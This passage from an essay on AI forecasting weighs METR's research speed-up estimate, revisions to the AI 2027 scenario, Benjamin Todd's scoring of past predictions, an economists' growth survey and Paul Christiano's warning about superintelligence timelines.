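There are two problems with this. First, METR's estimate is uncertain, so a surprising result should be discounted somewhat. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7, and that a report like METR's is six times as likely in that case as otherwise. After reading the report, the forecaster should raise the chance to only 20%. Second, the 4% may have been badly wrong, in which case the model that produced it is a poor guide to what happens next, even after filtering.

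The team also made simpler extrapolations that don't depend on the full model, and these gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They support the new forecast better, but several use Anthropic's own figures or its staff's estimates of their productivity, so they could have the same errors.

These revisions show that the method can't yet distinguish 2027 from the early 2030s with much confidence, so the range in each forecast is much more informative than the central date. The forecast moved by years when the team corrected its equations, and by years again when one report appeared. Revising in both directions is better than defending a date, and the team published its reasons each time.

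METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, but Naam finds that agents inside AI companies can dependably do only much shorter tasks than the scenario predicted. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI can double the pace of research well before it is reliable enough to replace the programmers. If the second is true, *AI 2027* overstated how much reliability the early part of a takeoff requires, though the later part may still need reliable AI.

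### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

One team's record is weak evidence about forecasters in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions from several groups, including his own, with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

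| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
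| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None by now |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

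Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate AI progress, though not by much. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei later said this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and Mowshowitz judged the prediction clearly wrong. Part of the mistake was to assume that everyone would soon be doing what a leading company could do with AI.

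Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he made forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be closer to a high score than it looks.

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual best score of 40.7%. Respondents underestimated performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points and AI companies' revenue by about half, but they overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the best model reached 81%. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, so a wrong growth rate had less time to compound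 than in a longer forecast.

Earlier long-range forecasts mostly put AI's arrival too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. The report was right that more computing power would drive progress, but its central date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Davidson's 2023 model moved that date about ten years earlier, and the AI Futures Project found that updating the model with recent data on computing power and algorithms gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

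Recent forecasts have mostly been too low on capability, somewhat too low on revenue and about right on the wider economy. This record is a reason to doubt predictions that AI is about to stall. But it doesn't support expecting a surge in economic growth, because forecasters who underestimated the models' capabilities didn't underestimate their effect on GDP.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year. That is above typical official and private forecasts, which are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

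An extra half a percentage point of growth a year is valuable, but it falls far short of even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. At 2.5% growth, the economy doubles in 28 years rather than four. Survey respondents who work at AI companies gave the same median as the economists. Their view of growth is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that change will take decades than to *AI 2027*.

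These numbers overstate the disagreement with AI forecasters, because a median leaves out unlikely outcomes. Someone who saw a 30% chance of explosive growth and a 70% chance of 2.5% growth would still give a median of 2.5%. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports sharp disagreement about how much AI will change the economy. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected substantial effects.

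The survey also closed before most of 2026's progress and eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. A new round might produce higher forecasts. But a takeoff inside AI companies could be well under way before GDP changed, so the economists could be right about growth for the next few years and still miss the takeoff.

### Christiano's warning and the case against overreacting

Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow, but in a November 2026 interview he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He said that AI had moved much faster than he had anticipated. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

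He had changed his mind because of METR's recent report and AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science. In a lecture that month, he argued that the same could happen in AI research, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He acknowledged that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but companies are investing much more in automating it.

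The comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research where a computer can quickly check the result, as it can with formal proofs. The breakthroughs in mathematics therefore make rapid automation of algorithm design more plausible, but they are weaker evidence about when AI will have the judgement to run a whole research programme.

In the lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano says that his estimates of the danger are not based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past cases, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

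His agreement with the AI Futures Project is also weaker confirmation than it might seem, because both changed their views in response to the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the people giving the warnings belong to a small community, and that the most important evidence in the report is secret. Most people in that community still think extreme risks are more likely years away than months away.

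Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long expected rapid progress, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks METR's report shouldn't have been such a shock. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, while Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A large revision was reasonable if people were catching up with evidence they had neglected, but the report itself may have contained less news than the size of the revision suggests.

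In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. He expects critics to dismiss all such forecasts if 2027 passes quietly, which would be a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year, another gives it 5%, and a reader trusts them equally. If superintelligence doesn't arrive that year, the reader should put 41% of their trust in the first forecaster and 59% in the second. If it does arrive, the first should get 87%. A quiet year would therefore be only mild evidence against Christiano, and weaker still if companies had deliberately held back for part of it.
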